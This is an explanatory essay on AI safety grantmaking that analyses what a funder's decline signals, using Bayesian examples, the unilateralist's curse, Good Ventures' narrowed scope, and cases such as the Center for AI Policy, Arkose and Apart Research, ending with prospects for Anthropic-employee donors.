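Funders who copy a lead funder's decline usually don't know the reason for it. The lead funder may have found a serious flaw in the project or had nobody free to read the application.

### Reasons for a decline

Funders often decline a project because they don't expect it to achieve enough. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) said that, apart from obvious misfits, most of the projects they turned down didn't look valuable enough even if carried out well. Some applicants wanted to study a question that didn't seem important, and others proposed a solution that didn't address the problem's main bottleneck. Less often, the manager doubted that the applicant could carry out the project well.

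Many declined projects are good, but not as good as others competing for the same money. The LTFF once published lightly fictionalized versions of the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of funds. It would have approved some of them with more donations, so a decline partly reflects how much money the funder had at the time.

Funders also turn down projects that they think someone else should support. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that this was very often why Open Philanthropy said no. For example, he thought local funders were a better fit for some policy organizations outside the United States. At other times, Open Philanthropy had different priorities that quarter. Tax law matters too, because an American private foundation owes a tax on any grant it earmarks for lobbying and must more closely supervise grants to groups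 that aren't public charities.

A funder may also decline a project it likes because it doesn't want to answer for the project in public, or decline one to avoid one side of a political argument. It may lack the staff to evaluate the proposal, as Coefficient has sometimes lacked them. Of these reasons, only doubts about the project or the applicant should lower another donor's opinion of either.

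### Adverse selection

In 2023 Linch warned new donors about *adverse selection*, in which projects still seeking money tend to include many that informed funders have already declined for good reason. The effect is strongest among projects a donor hears about through the usual channels, since these have probably applied to the usual funders. A project known only to a few of the founder's friends may not have applied anywhere.

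Linch gave examples, changing some details and merging some cases to protect the applicants. One academic asked for money for research described in the application as a new line of work, in a field that none of the LTFF's managers knew. Linch eventually found a respected scientist in a neighboring field, who said that researchers there commonly did this kind of work. Another applicant had a promising proposal, but the LTFF had paid for that person's research before and had received no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation. A donor who read only the application would have seen nothing wrong in either case. Other funders later supported many of the projects on Linch's list.

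In another case, an applicant's history contained a few minor warning signs. Linch started to investigate but learned that another funder had already funded the applicant, apparently without making the same checks. Linch followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If the other funder had waited for the LTFF, the field might have lost a good project.

Linch chose these examples partly because they involved a risk of harm, so they make declines look more alarming than they usually are. The LTFF usually declined applications because it thought the likely results didn't justify the cost.

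A later funder who comes across an unfunded project can't easily tell which of four things has happened:

- No other funder has looked at it.
- Another funder declined it for good reasons.
- Another funder declined it for bad reasons.
- Another funder declined it for reasons that don't matter to her.

Linch wasn't sure what a donor should do about this, but thought it risky to assume that every unfunded project has something wrong with it. A commenter pointed out that the right response depends on how common each reason for declining is. If funders mostly turn people away because they have run out of money, a decline means nothing. The commenter added that a decline may apply to a weak proposal that the applicant has since improved.

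### How much one decline should count

In the earlier Bayes example, where the lead funder approved 60% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones, a decline lowered the chance that a group was good from 20% to 10%. But that assumed the funder judged every application on its merits.

Suppose instead that 100 of 200 applications are out of scope and the funder declines them regardless of quality. Twenty of those come from good groups. Among the 100 in-scope applications, the funder declines 8 from good groups and 72 from bad ones. In total, 28 of the 180 declined groups are good, or 16%, so a decline tells a follower much less than in the previous case.

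The difference can decide whether a group gets funded. Suppose a follower evaluates groups as accurately as the lead funder, makes mistakes independently, and funds a group only if she thinks it is more likely good than not. The table shows what she should believe about a group before and after she evaluates it favorably.

| What she knows about the lead funder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It hasn't seen the application | 20% | 60% |
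| It declined because of scope | 20% | 60% |
| It declined, reason unknown | 16% | 53% |
| It declined on merit | 10% | 40% |

She should fund the group in every case except the last. If she treats an unexplained decline as a judgment on merit, she will turn away a group she should support.

Several declines can be much stronger evidence than one, provided that the funders reached them separately. Each decline on merit multiplies the odds that a group is good by 4/9. After three independent ones, the odds fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 46:

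1/4 × (4/9)³ ≈ 0.022

The chance that the group is good is then about 2%. If the second and third funders merely copied the first, the chance stays at 10%, no matter how many more funders do the same. If each of the three independently declines half of all applications because of scope, three unexplained declines leave a 9% chance, so together they are about as informative as one decline on merit.

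When three funders decline a founder, they may therefore have made three independent judgments, or one may have made a judgment and the others deferred to it. Another commenter on Linch's post concluded that a donor should defer more in a field where most people investigate for themselves, and investigate more herself in a field where most people defer.

### The unilateralist's curse

If funders do judge independently, there is a different problem. A project usually needs only one funder's approval, and the funder most likely to approve it is the one that overrates it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this as a general problem for people who share a goal but can each act alone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In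 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected them to do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each person estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Nobody is selfish, and the estimates are unbiased. Even so, if the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 16% with one person and about 50% with four.

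The rates in the Bayes example give a similar result. A funder backs a given bad project 10% of the time, so the chance that at least one of five independent funders backs it is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

On the other hand, all five decline a given good project only 0.4⁵ of the time, or about 1%. Other rules strike a different balance:

| Who must approve | Bad project funded | Good project missed |
|---|---|---|
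| One funder, deciding alone | 10% | 40% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 1% |
| At least two of five | 8% | 9% |
| At least three of five | 1% | 32% |

Requiring two approvals out of five beats relying on a single funder on both counts, though it takes five times as many evaluations. If four of the five funders always copy the first, the results are the same as in the top row. Copying therefore protects the field from the curse, but it also makes the field miss many more good projects.

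Funding 41% of bad groups may be acceptable if more good groups also get funded. Among 100 applicants, five independent funders would together support about 20 good groups and 33 bad ones, compared with 12 good and 8 bad for one funder. Supporting the additional 8 good groups and 25 bad ones is worthwhile if each good group does more than about three times as much good as each bad one wastes or destroys.

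A commenter from Manifund thought that AI safety funding probably meets a test of this kind. If one project in 100 is worth 1,000 points, four do 100 points of damage each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them gains 600 points. But if two are worth 1,000 points each and three do 1,000 points of damage each, funding all of them loses 1,000 points. The commenter guessed that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. Another commenter replied that a startup investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can pay for someone combative and unconvincing to represent the field.

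*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. Entrepreneurs, too, should try things that most people expect to fail. The curse matters more for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of disaster, and Armstrong thought future AI combined all three. A small grant for interpretability research looks more like the drug molecule, since other funders will examine the results before the group grows, whereas a grant to publish something dangerous does its damage before anyone can check.

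Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, hold a vote, or ask what the project would be worth if they were the most optimistic person considering it. That last question can change a funder's decision. If she likes a project that four others have independently declined on merit, the chance that it is good is below 6%, but the chance rises to 40% if three of those four copied the first.

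*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves found little historical support for their advice. They accept that defiant individuals have often brought about progress, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The same may be true of AI safety funders if they defer to each other as much as some insiders think.

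### Good Ventures narrows its giving

The clearest case of declines that had little to do with merit began in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas of work. These areas accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one program. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. Good Ventures said that its leaders had taken on more areas than they had time to engage with, and that its decision to leave these grantees was "not reflective of the value of their work". Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision.

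The announcement didn't list the areas. Alexander Berger mentioned one, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. He also said they would now set a higher bar for grants that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited time.

In the public discussion that followed, Dustin Moskovitz said that controversial grants used up energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and he objected when people reduced these concerns to a fear of bad publicity. He had once proposed funding an independent body to make such grants, but his team convinced him that the public would still hold him responsible for them.

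Moskovitz also said he had tried to make finer distinctions before resorting to "broad strokes", but couldn't connect his impressions of grants when they were made with how they later turned out. A funder that excludes a whole category in this way hasn't judged each group in it, so a donor who learns that Good Ventures won't support a group may have learned only which category the group belongs to.

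In October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, along with more kinds of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, partly case by case. He didn't expect this to change much in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more outside donors. But a group that Good Ventures had ruled out in 2024 could now be eligible without having changed.

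### Whose decision is it?

Good Ventures can turn down a grant that Coefficient's staff want to make, so it isn't obvious whose opinion a decline reflects. Muehlhauser and Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, argued about this in November 2024.

Muehlhauser wrote his post to correct what he saw as misunderstandings. He said that a decline "says nothing about why we declined" and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Open Philanthropy could also often find other donors for projects that didn't suit Good Ventures.

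Habryka replied that a decline used to be quite informative. He said that until about 2023, Good Ventures almost never refused a recommendation from Open Philanthropy, and if Open Philanthropy turned a project down, people could roughly assume that most of its staff thought other grants would do more good. After that, a project also had to suit Good Ventures or one of several donors who had weaker ties to Open Philanthropy and refused most of its suggestions. He wanted people to stop using the phrase "OP is funding X", and Muehlhauser agreed.

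Muehlhauser denied that a decline from Open Philanthropy had ever shown what most of its staff thought, because staff often disagreed and never decided by majority vote. Habryka answered that staff had told him, as late as 2023, that it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to turn down a grant that most of them considered much better than average. Both could be right, since an organization can decide without a vote and still rarely go against what most of its staff think.

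They also disagreed about how much difference the other donors made. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his AI governance team, and Habryka accepted that the share there could be substantially lower. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars were available for right-of-center policy work and that his team had spent years looking for good projects in that area. Habryka thought the team wasn't meeting most of the people who could run them.

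They disagreed about the past, but they agreed that since 2024 a missing Good Ventures grant has been poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy's staff think, which matters more to a donor. A donor who wants to know what the staff think has to ask them. Even asking may not help, because, as Habryka noted, staff might not evaluate a project if they can't think of anyone who would pay for it.

### Two to five times as cost-effective

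If a large funder passes over good projects for reasons other than merit, other donors have an opportunity to fund them. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it could offer outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning those Good Ventures would drop first if it had less money.

Besides its own blind spots and Good Ventures' limited scope, Coefficient gave two reasons. Some groups, especially in policy, are more effective with money from particular sources. A European policy group benefits from identifiably European funders, and a conservative group from conservative ones. It also argued that the whole field was short of money, with climate work receiving about 20 times as much philanthropy.

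A shortage of money across the whole field can't explain the gap by itself, because it makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable too. Something must also be stopping Good Ventures from moving its money to the better projects. This could be, for example, its limits on scope or a grantee's wish not to depend on Good Ventures.

Part of the multiple may come from grantees that cap Good Ventures' share of their funding, so that each outside dollar lets Good Ventures add another. Suppose a dollar given to such a group does *v* times as much good as a marginal Good Ventures dollar. An outside dollar brings the group two dollars but leaves Good Ventures one dollar less for its marginal grants, so the net gain is 2*v* − 1. A multiple of two to five would then require the group to be only 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as the marginal grant. Coefficient gave its reasons for the estimate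 but not the calculation, so a donor can't tell whether the estimate accounts for this effect.

Coefficient was also recruiting donors at the time. Berger described support for other funders as a major new direction from 2024, as Good Ventures neared its founders' intended level of spending. The estimate may also be out of date, because Good Ventures loosened its limits in the same week that Coefficient published it, which should shrink the gap. But Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explained that Good Ventures was speeding up its giving overall. If it spends more on AI safety without widening its scope further, its marginal grants there will get weaker, and the projects it leaves out will look better by comparison.

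Coefficient's claim covers projects that its staff chose to recommend to someone else. They don't recommend most of the projects Coefficient declines, so none of this means that a typical declined project is good value for money.

### Refusals to renew

A funder knows much more about a past grantee than about a new applicant, because it has seen what the group did with its first grant. Linch thought that mediocre results from an earlier LTFF grant were perhaps the most common reason for a decline on the list of examples. If a funder refuses to renew a grant on merit, other donors should therefore take that more seriously than a first decline.

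A group that loses its funding may still be a better prospect than one that never got a grant. In the Bayes example, 12 of the 20 groups that the lead funder supported were good. Suppose that when they ask for more money, the funder judges them afresh and refuses 20% of the good groups and 90% of the bad ones. On average, it then refuses 2.4 good groups and 7.2 bad ones, so a group that loses its funding has a 25% chance of being good. That is down from 60% before the refusal, but still above the 10% chance for a group that the funder declined the first time.

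If the funder refused to renew because it was leaving the area, the chance stays at 60%, and other donors have found a group that passed a careful funder's review and suddenly needs money. If it refused because the group's work was disappointing, they should look for something better. The reason therefore matters even more for a refusal to renew than for a first decline.

Outsiders can notice a refusal to renew more easily than a first decline because they can see a group's published grants stop. But they can misread this, since the group may not have asked for more money, or the funder may have made an *exit grant*, a final grant that gives a group time to find other support. In a list of grants, an exit grant looks like a sign of continued confidence.

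When a large funder leaves a whole area, many of its grantees start looking for money at once. One commenter on the Good Ventures announcement compared this to a mass layoff, which makes it harder for each worker to find a new job. Other donors therefore can't infer much about one of those groups from how long it takes to replace its funding.

### Should funders share their reasons?

Donors would make fewer of these mistakes if funders explained their declines, but Linch thought that publishing the reasons was often impractical and sometimes unethical. Some reasons rest on private information, and writing them up takes time. Public criticism from a powerful funder can also look like an attack on someone weaker, scare off good applicants, or start an information cascade.

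Linch preferred that funders share some concerns privately among themselves. A critic answered that most of the objections to publishing apply equally to a private network, and some apply more strongly, because an applicant can't correct a rumor she never hears. The critic thought funders should speak publicly about fraud or plagiarism, report openly when a large grant achieved nothing, and otherwise mostly keep quiet. Another commenter was uneasy about funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant.

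The critic's worry has some mathematical support. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a project. If five funders share their doubts and each treats anyone else's "no" as final, a good project gets funded only when all five like it. At the rates used here, that happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A private network could easily work this way if funders shared their verdicts without the evidence for them.

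Giving the reasons only to the applicant would avoid many of these problems, and applicants could then decide whether to share them. But the LTFF didn't usually give detailed reasons. Linch once wrote a fairly elaborate explanation for an applicant but was talked out of sending it, which Linch thought was probably right. Linch would have liked to give more feedback if the fund had had about three times as many grantmakers, but faster decisions and closer evaluation were higher priorities.

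Others wanted more openness. The Manifund commenter suggested an online channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read, and would have been happy to share almost all of Manifund's thoughts there. The co-founder of a platform for AI safety projects argued that publishing the reason for a decline can help the applicant, since other donors have no reason to suspect anything worse if they learn that the funder only declined because it couldn't find an expert to assess the work.

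A funder could partly do this by publishing only a broad category for each decline, such as "out of scope" or "no time to evaluate". In the example, knowing that a decline was about scope raises the follower's estimate from 16% back to 20%, and it reveals nothing private. But if a funder gave a harmless reason whenever it had one, people would soon infer that declines without a reason were for something more damaging to the applicant.

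## What happened to organizations that leading funders turned down

Most rejections stay private. The publicly known cases are mainly organizations that went public because they were running out of money, and nearly all of those had raised some before. A group that has not yet raised money has only a proposal to show a funder, while one at the end of its early funding has a record, and one that loses a longtime funder may have a whole staff to pay.

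### The Center for AI Policy

The best-documented case is the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced AI models. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. CAIP announced at the time that its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It later thanked an organization sponsored by Jaan Tallinn on its website for seed funding, which may be the same money. Most of its support came from individuals whose names it kept private.

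Nearly everything outsiders know about CAIP's fundraising comes from its executive director, the lawyer Jason Green-Lowe. He wrote his account in May and June 2025, first while asking for donations and then while closing the organization. It is one side of a dispute, though he published several of the funders' emails. He also compiled the census of grantmakers' backgrounds described earlier.

According to Green-Lowe, raising money was easy in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee and about one hour raising a year's pay for them. He hired as fast as he could, and by January 2025 CAIP had ten staff. Its budget was about $1.6 million a year.

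The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) then lost more than half its income. By May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. In June it stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least $900,000 in total.

CAIP's record was hard to judge. Its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe argued that Congress moves slowly and that CAIP was preparing for the moment when a disaster or public pressure made lawmakers act. If he was right, CAIP would have had few laws to show after two years whether it was run well or badly.

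### The reasons funders gave

| Funder | What it told CAIP |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), March 2024 | A form letter without reasons |
| Open Philanthropy | Few donors can fund lobbying groups, so its bar for them is especially high; it doubted CAIP's political skills and found its lobbying record too weak |
| Longview | Its donors couldn't fund every promising AI policy group, and it preferred others |
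| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommenders | Other US policy groups were stronger or had done more to change policy |
| Macroscopic Ventures | It had discussed CAIP with advisers and decided against a grant |

In his May appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that no funder had been able to share a specific criticism. Open Philanthropy did give one in its final email, which he published afterward. It praised CAIP's thinking on policy but considered the group poorly suited to lobbying, CAIP's main activity. Green-Lowe objected that the email gave no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell how strong a lobbying record CAIP would have needed.

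One major donor told Green-Lowe that it looked at how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe didn't see why this counted against CAIP, since he thought its proposals would do much more good than most, though they were less likely to pass. Whether it did depends on the size of those two differences, and neither side published estimates. If a law would do ten times as much good as a rival proposal but is only a twentieth as likely to pass, its expected benefit is half as large.

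The list of funders that declined also needs some correction. A former CAIP employee wrote that SFF had supported the group at some point, so the recommenders' comments may explain why certain individuals didn't back it rather than why the whole fund declined. Green-Lowe also named Manifund among the funders he had approached without success, but someone at Manifund replied that they hadn't spoken with CAIP before and would be happy to pass on at least $50,000 if donors gave that much through the site.

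The other funders have said less in public. Green-Lowe sent a draft of his criticisms to all five funders in the table a week before publishing it. Several corrected facts, but he thought none of the corrections changed his main point. None of the five seems to have published its reasons for turning CAIP down.

### Did the funders copy one another?

Some people relied on other people's opinions. One SFF recommender, who admitted they weren't a Washington insider, wrote of "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Some of the funders and donors who declined told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. Macroscopic had consulted advisers but didn't name them or share their views.

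Other funders had evidence of their own. Open Philanthropy had received information from CAIP over several months and came to think better of the lobbying record than it had at first. A funder only copying another's decline would have had no reason to revise its opinion upward. Longview had completed several other investigations and talked to its most reliable donors before it declined.

Three managers at the LTFF had different views of CAIP. One, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought that political advocacy was unpromising in general and that CAIP wasn't getting the results he wanted. A second worried that CAIP was mixing up the danger of human extinction with ordinary problems of unreliable AI. A third didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view. It isn't clear which of them, if any, took part in the decision.

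The timing also counts against the idea that the first decline simply set off a cascade of others. The LTFF turned CAIP down in March 2024, and Green-Lowe was still raising money and hiring for months afterward. However, other donors may not have known about that decline.

Several funders may also have asked the same few people in Washington about CAIP, in which case their rejections reflected only one or two judgments. Nobody has published the names of the people they asked, so the extent of any overlap is unknown.

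The funders also faced some of the same constraints. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes. Many foundations can't give to such groups, and SFF had announced a limit on its grants to them in 2025. The former employee was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, and someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5% as a best guess. With so little money available, several funders could separately decide that the same rival groups deserved it more.

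Some commenters suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that want to slow those companies down. Tallinn is a counterexample, because he was an early investor in Anthropic and still helped pay for CAIP.

#### The departure of a co-founder

Thomas Larsen, CAIP's co-founder and first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after CAIP launched. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP was powerful enough to succeed in the short time he thought was left before superintelligence. He also wanted to do more research, writing and forecasting.

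One commenter guessed that CAIP had raised money easily because people in AI safety knew and trusted Larsen, and that it struggled after he left. Green-Lowe thought this was the most important part of the story and that funders had given the departure far too much weight. But outside donors have few better sources than a co-founder who has seen the organization from the inside and leaves because he doubts its plan. They can infer much less about the organization if he leaves because he wants to do a different kind of work.

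The former employee at first blamed the closure on funders' dislike of advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world told him that CAIP's own problems mattered more, and he came to partly agree. CAIP had hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them. Two founding team members left early, partly because of disagreements about its direction. Nobody he spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

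Separate judgments, some based on the same informants, seem to explain the declines better than funders copying one another. The case for copying is stronger in 2024, when CAIP was popular. A donor can't learn much about a lobbying group in half an hour, so the people who wrote six-figure checks must have relied on something else, such as Larsen's reputation or the earlier funders' approval. Such support is as fragile as any information cascade, but Green-Lowe had treated it as a forecast of future income and hired accordingly.

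### How smaller donors read the declines

CAIP, which the main funders had turned down, appealed to the public for money. One individual donor decided, after sleeping on it, that CAIP was probably the best use of extra money in the field and gave $10,000, enough to cover a little over two days of its costs.

Another commenter warned of adverse selection and would hesitate to support CAIP without learning more. If the big funders had turned CAIP down only because political work is difficult to fund, the commenter would have expected them to recommend it to less constrained donors or to say publicly that they had no serious objection.

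A third person found CAIP's proposals compelling but didn't want to give alone. Lobbying depends on relationships that take years to build, so a donation would be worth much more if CAIP survived. This person hadn't concluded from the declines that CAIP was bad, but the declines still made a gift less attractive because they made CAIP more likely to close anyway. CAIP's appeal on Manifund partly addressed this problem by paying out nothing unless donors pledged at least $50,000 in total.

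Donors can more easily ignore other funders' decisions when they have direct experience of a project, which most donors lack. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a researcher at Apollo explained giving €5,000 to the camp, a training program that was failing to get funding. The researcher had attended it two years earlier and was still working on the project started there. About four of the six people on the researcher's team had also attended the camp.

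### Arkose and Apart Research

Two other established groups ran short of money in 2025. Arkose tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals in AI safety, and held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. In its last year, it applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones. It got little or no feedback, and closed rather than drastically change its plans based on guesses about what funders would like.

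Arkose reported that 78% of the professionals who gave feedback said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so that is about 41% of everyone Arkose called. They also answered right after the call, when they could report their intentions but hadn't yet done much. Commenters asked whether Arkose had tracked later career changes or publications, which would have been better evidence.

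Arkose guessed that funders feared a clumsy approach might put senior researchers off AI safety. If so, a later donor could have looked at how the calls went and judged the risk herself. If funders had instead doubted the team or preferred another project, she would have needed to check something else. Without knowing their reasons, she could not tell what to check, only how many funders had declined.

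Apart Research had a similar problem but survived. It finds new AI safety researchers through weekend hackathons and helps the most promising ones publish. In 2025 it warned that its money would run out in June and asked the public for $954,800, enough to pay eight staff and run its programs for a year. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months.

In a reply to the forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart blamed its shortfall on an unexpected rejection by the LTFF. Apart said it had exceeded the requirements of its previous LTFF grant and was confident of getting another. It also said that its application was the second-best its LTFF evaluator had seen, and that the fund rejected it only because it didn't have enough money for such a large grant. The LTFF's account isn't public. If Apart is right, a donor who took the rejection as a bad sign would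 have concluded nearly the opposite of what the evaluator did.

Apart was also disappointed by Open Philanthropy, which it thought had never looked closely enough at its work. But Open Philanthropy had kept funding Apart. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, a record of grants, lists $161,280 for hackathons in January 2025 and an earlier grant in December 2022. The hackathon grant was for a particular program, whereas Apart needed money for the whole organization.

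The public campaign started slowly and at one point had raised only $346 on Manifund. It had raised $619,921 when it ended in July 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. That was 65% of the goal, or nearly eight months of the planned budget, and almost as much as Apart had raised in the previous year. Donors gave this much even though Apart was looking for a new chief executive. Apart Research said its co-founder Esben Kran was filling in while also building a related company. Later that year, Apart sought money again, this time to expand.

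Apart may have managed this because more than 3,500 people had taken part in its events. Some of them could give money, and many could describe publicly what Apart had done for them. Apart said it had underestimated how much such stories mattered and had included too few in its grant applications. Arkose had spoken with fewer than a tenth as many people and chose to close instead of running a similar campaign.

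### Losing an existing funder

The Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI, lost Open Philanthropy's support more gradually. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a final grant of $1,866,559, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*. It was described as an exit grant and was expected to cover about a year of operations. It followed another grant that April.

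The description gave no reason for the exit. Good Ventures announced its narrower scope eight months later, so that announcement is unlikely to explain it. The Center for AI Safety continued without Open Philanthropy and was still accepting donations in 2026 through its page *Help us mitigate AI risks*. SFF has also supported its lobbying arm.

A year's notice gives an organization time to approach other funders and to cut its spending if they decline. CAIP had about a month's money left when it made its public appeal, although Open Philanthropy had never funded it and so had no support to phase out. One case isn't enough to tell how much the exit grant helped. The Center for AI Safety was older and better known than CAIP, and might have found new donors more easily even without the grant.

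Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs, operates LessWrong and the event venue Lighthaven. Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for it in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023. Habryka later announced that Lightcone could no longer get money from Good Ventures. Lightcone then turned to other donors. Manifund's records, for example, show a $25,000 grant from one of its regrantors in December 2025, less than 1% of the amount Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023.

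Donors had less reason to suspect a hidden problem at Lightcone than at CAIP because, according to the commenter who warned about adverse selection, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy had publicly spoken up for Lightcone. A statement like that is easy for a funder to make and can undo some of the damage when the funder leaves for reasons other than quality.

When Good Ventures leaves several areas at once, other donors may replace its money in some and not in others. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and apparently for its research on digital minds. A few months later, another foundation had promised to keep the insect work going through 2026. The digital minds research had attracted some new money but no long-term commitments, and other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. These differences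 seem to have depended more on which causes other donors already cared about than on the quality of each project.

### Declined first, funded later

If funders sometimes turn down good new organizations, some of those organizations should later win support from the same funder or another. Clear public examples are hard to find. The best evidence is probably Linch's list of projects that the LTFF had declined, many of which other funders later supported. But Linch disguised the projects, so outsiders can't check how they turned out.

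Timaeus, the research group whose funding history appears earlier, comes close. According to its report in Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), it asked the public for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680, or 12%. Grants from Coefficient Giving, SFF and the UK government's AI Security Institute covered the rest of what it needed to keep operating. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* records $1,557,000 for it in January 2025 alone.

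A donor who judged Timaeus by its failed appeal would have badly underestimated its prospects. But the appeal's failure doesn't count as a decline, since many people who didn't give had probably never seen the appeal, and no major funder is known to have turned Timaeus down before supporting it. Coefficient Giving's later grant to Resolution, which Timaeus joined, is also weak evidence about the earlier appeal, because Coefficient describes Resolution as a new organization under another researcher, Geoffrey Irving.

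Manifund has grown without Open Philanthropy's help. In the discussion that followed Good Ventures' change of scope, someone at Manifund wrote that Open Philanthropy had never funded it. The writer guessed that Manifund had at first been too hard for a large funder to understand and had later seemed too risky for the funder's reputation. But the comment doesn't mention an application, so Open Philanthropy may never have turned Manifund down.

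Even less is known about people whom funders turned down before they had started anything. One was a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years' experience in public advocacy. He hoped to launch an AI safety communications project and spent several weeks negotiating with Open Philanthropy, which then declined without a detailed explanation. His case is public only because Green-Lowe spoke with him and wrote about it.

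### The applicants nobody counts

No one knows what share of declined organizations survive. An applicant has little to gain from telling donors that another funder turned it down, and a founder who gives up and takes another job usually leaves no public trace.

Counting only the known cases would be misleading. Suppose funders decline 100 new groups. Twenty find money elsewhere and appear in other funders' grant lists, ten close and publish an explanation, and the other 70 quietly give up. Someone working from public records would find 30 groups and conclude that two-thirds survived, when only 20% did. The actual survival rate could be higher or lower.

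Some projects disappear before any funder can decline them, so they never appear in lists of declined applications. In October 2023 a Manifund regrantor gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The money paid for five weeks of research, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. About a year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview, according to Manifund. If Long had taken a job instead, Eleos might never have existed.

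A funder could look up the groups it declined two or three years earlier and record which ones are still working and who funded them. That would give a survival rate but wouldn't show whether the declines were mistakes, because some groups that survive achieve nothing, and the staff of a group that closes may do more good in their next jobs. To judge its declines, the funder would also have to estimate what each group would have done with the money, which is about as hard as evaluating the original application.

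## Ways to keep funders' judgments independent as new donors arrive

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Its founders and employees now have a lot of money to give away, and some of them will want to spend it on AI safety. How they decide what to fund will determine whether they improve the field's judgment or only add to its budget.

### The Anthropic donors

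Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. The founders may also have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares.

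Employees' money should arrive sooner. About half of the staff have pledged shares to charity through a program in which the company matches longer-serving employees three to one and newer ones one to one. The news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from longer-serving employees. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, though the restrictions end by mid-May at the latest. Money they put in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, could take longer to reach grantees.

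Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but 5% of the employees' pledges and the match would be $3.8 billion, about twice what the field's funders expected to give in 2026. A few dozen full-time evaluators can't look closely at all the grants that much money would fund, so newcomers will have to copy an established funder, delegate to someone, or judge for themselves.

There is little evidence yet about whether new donors are choosing to judge for themselves or rely on others, since most of them can't give yet. Some may want to judge for themselves. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* recounts that two of the company's founders, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, spent a car ride as doctoral students discussing how to investigate which causes do the most good. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that most new donors will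 instead default to safe, well-known organizations or hand their money to cautious regranting bodies that "make correlated mistakes". He was recommending an alternative in which he is a paid evaluator, but the prediction seems reasonable for busy people who are experts in other fields.

The new donors will also bring fewer independent opinions than their number suggests, because they work at the same company and probably hear about many of the same projects. Their money isn't independent of the older donors' money either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash in AI companies' value could shrink old and new donors' budgets together. Better ways of judging grants wouldn't reduce that risk.

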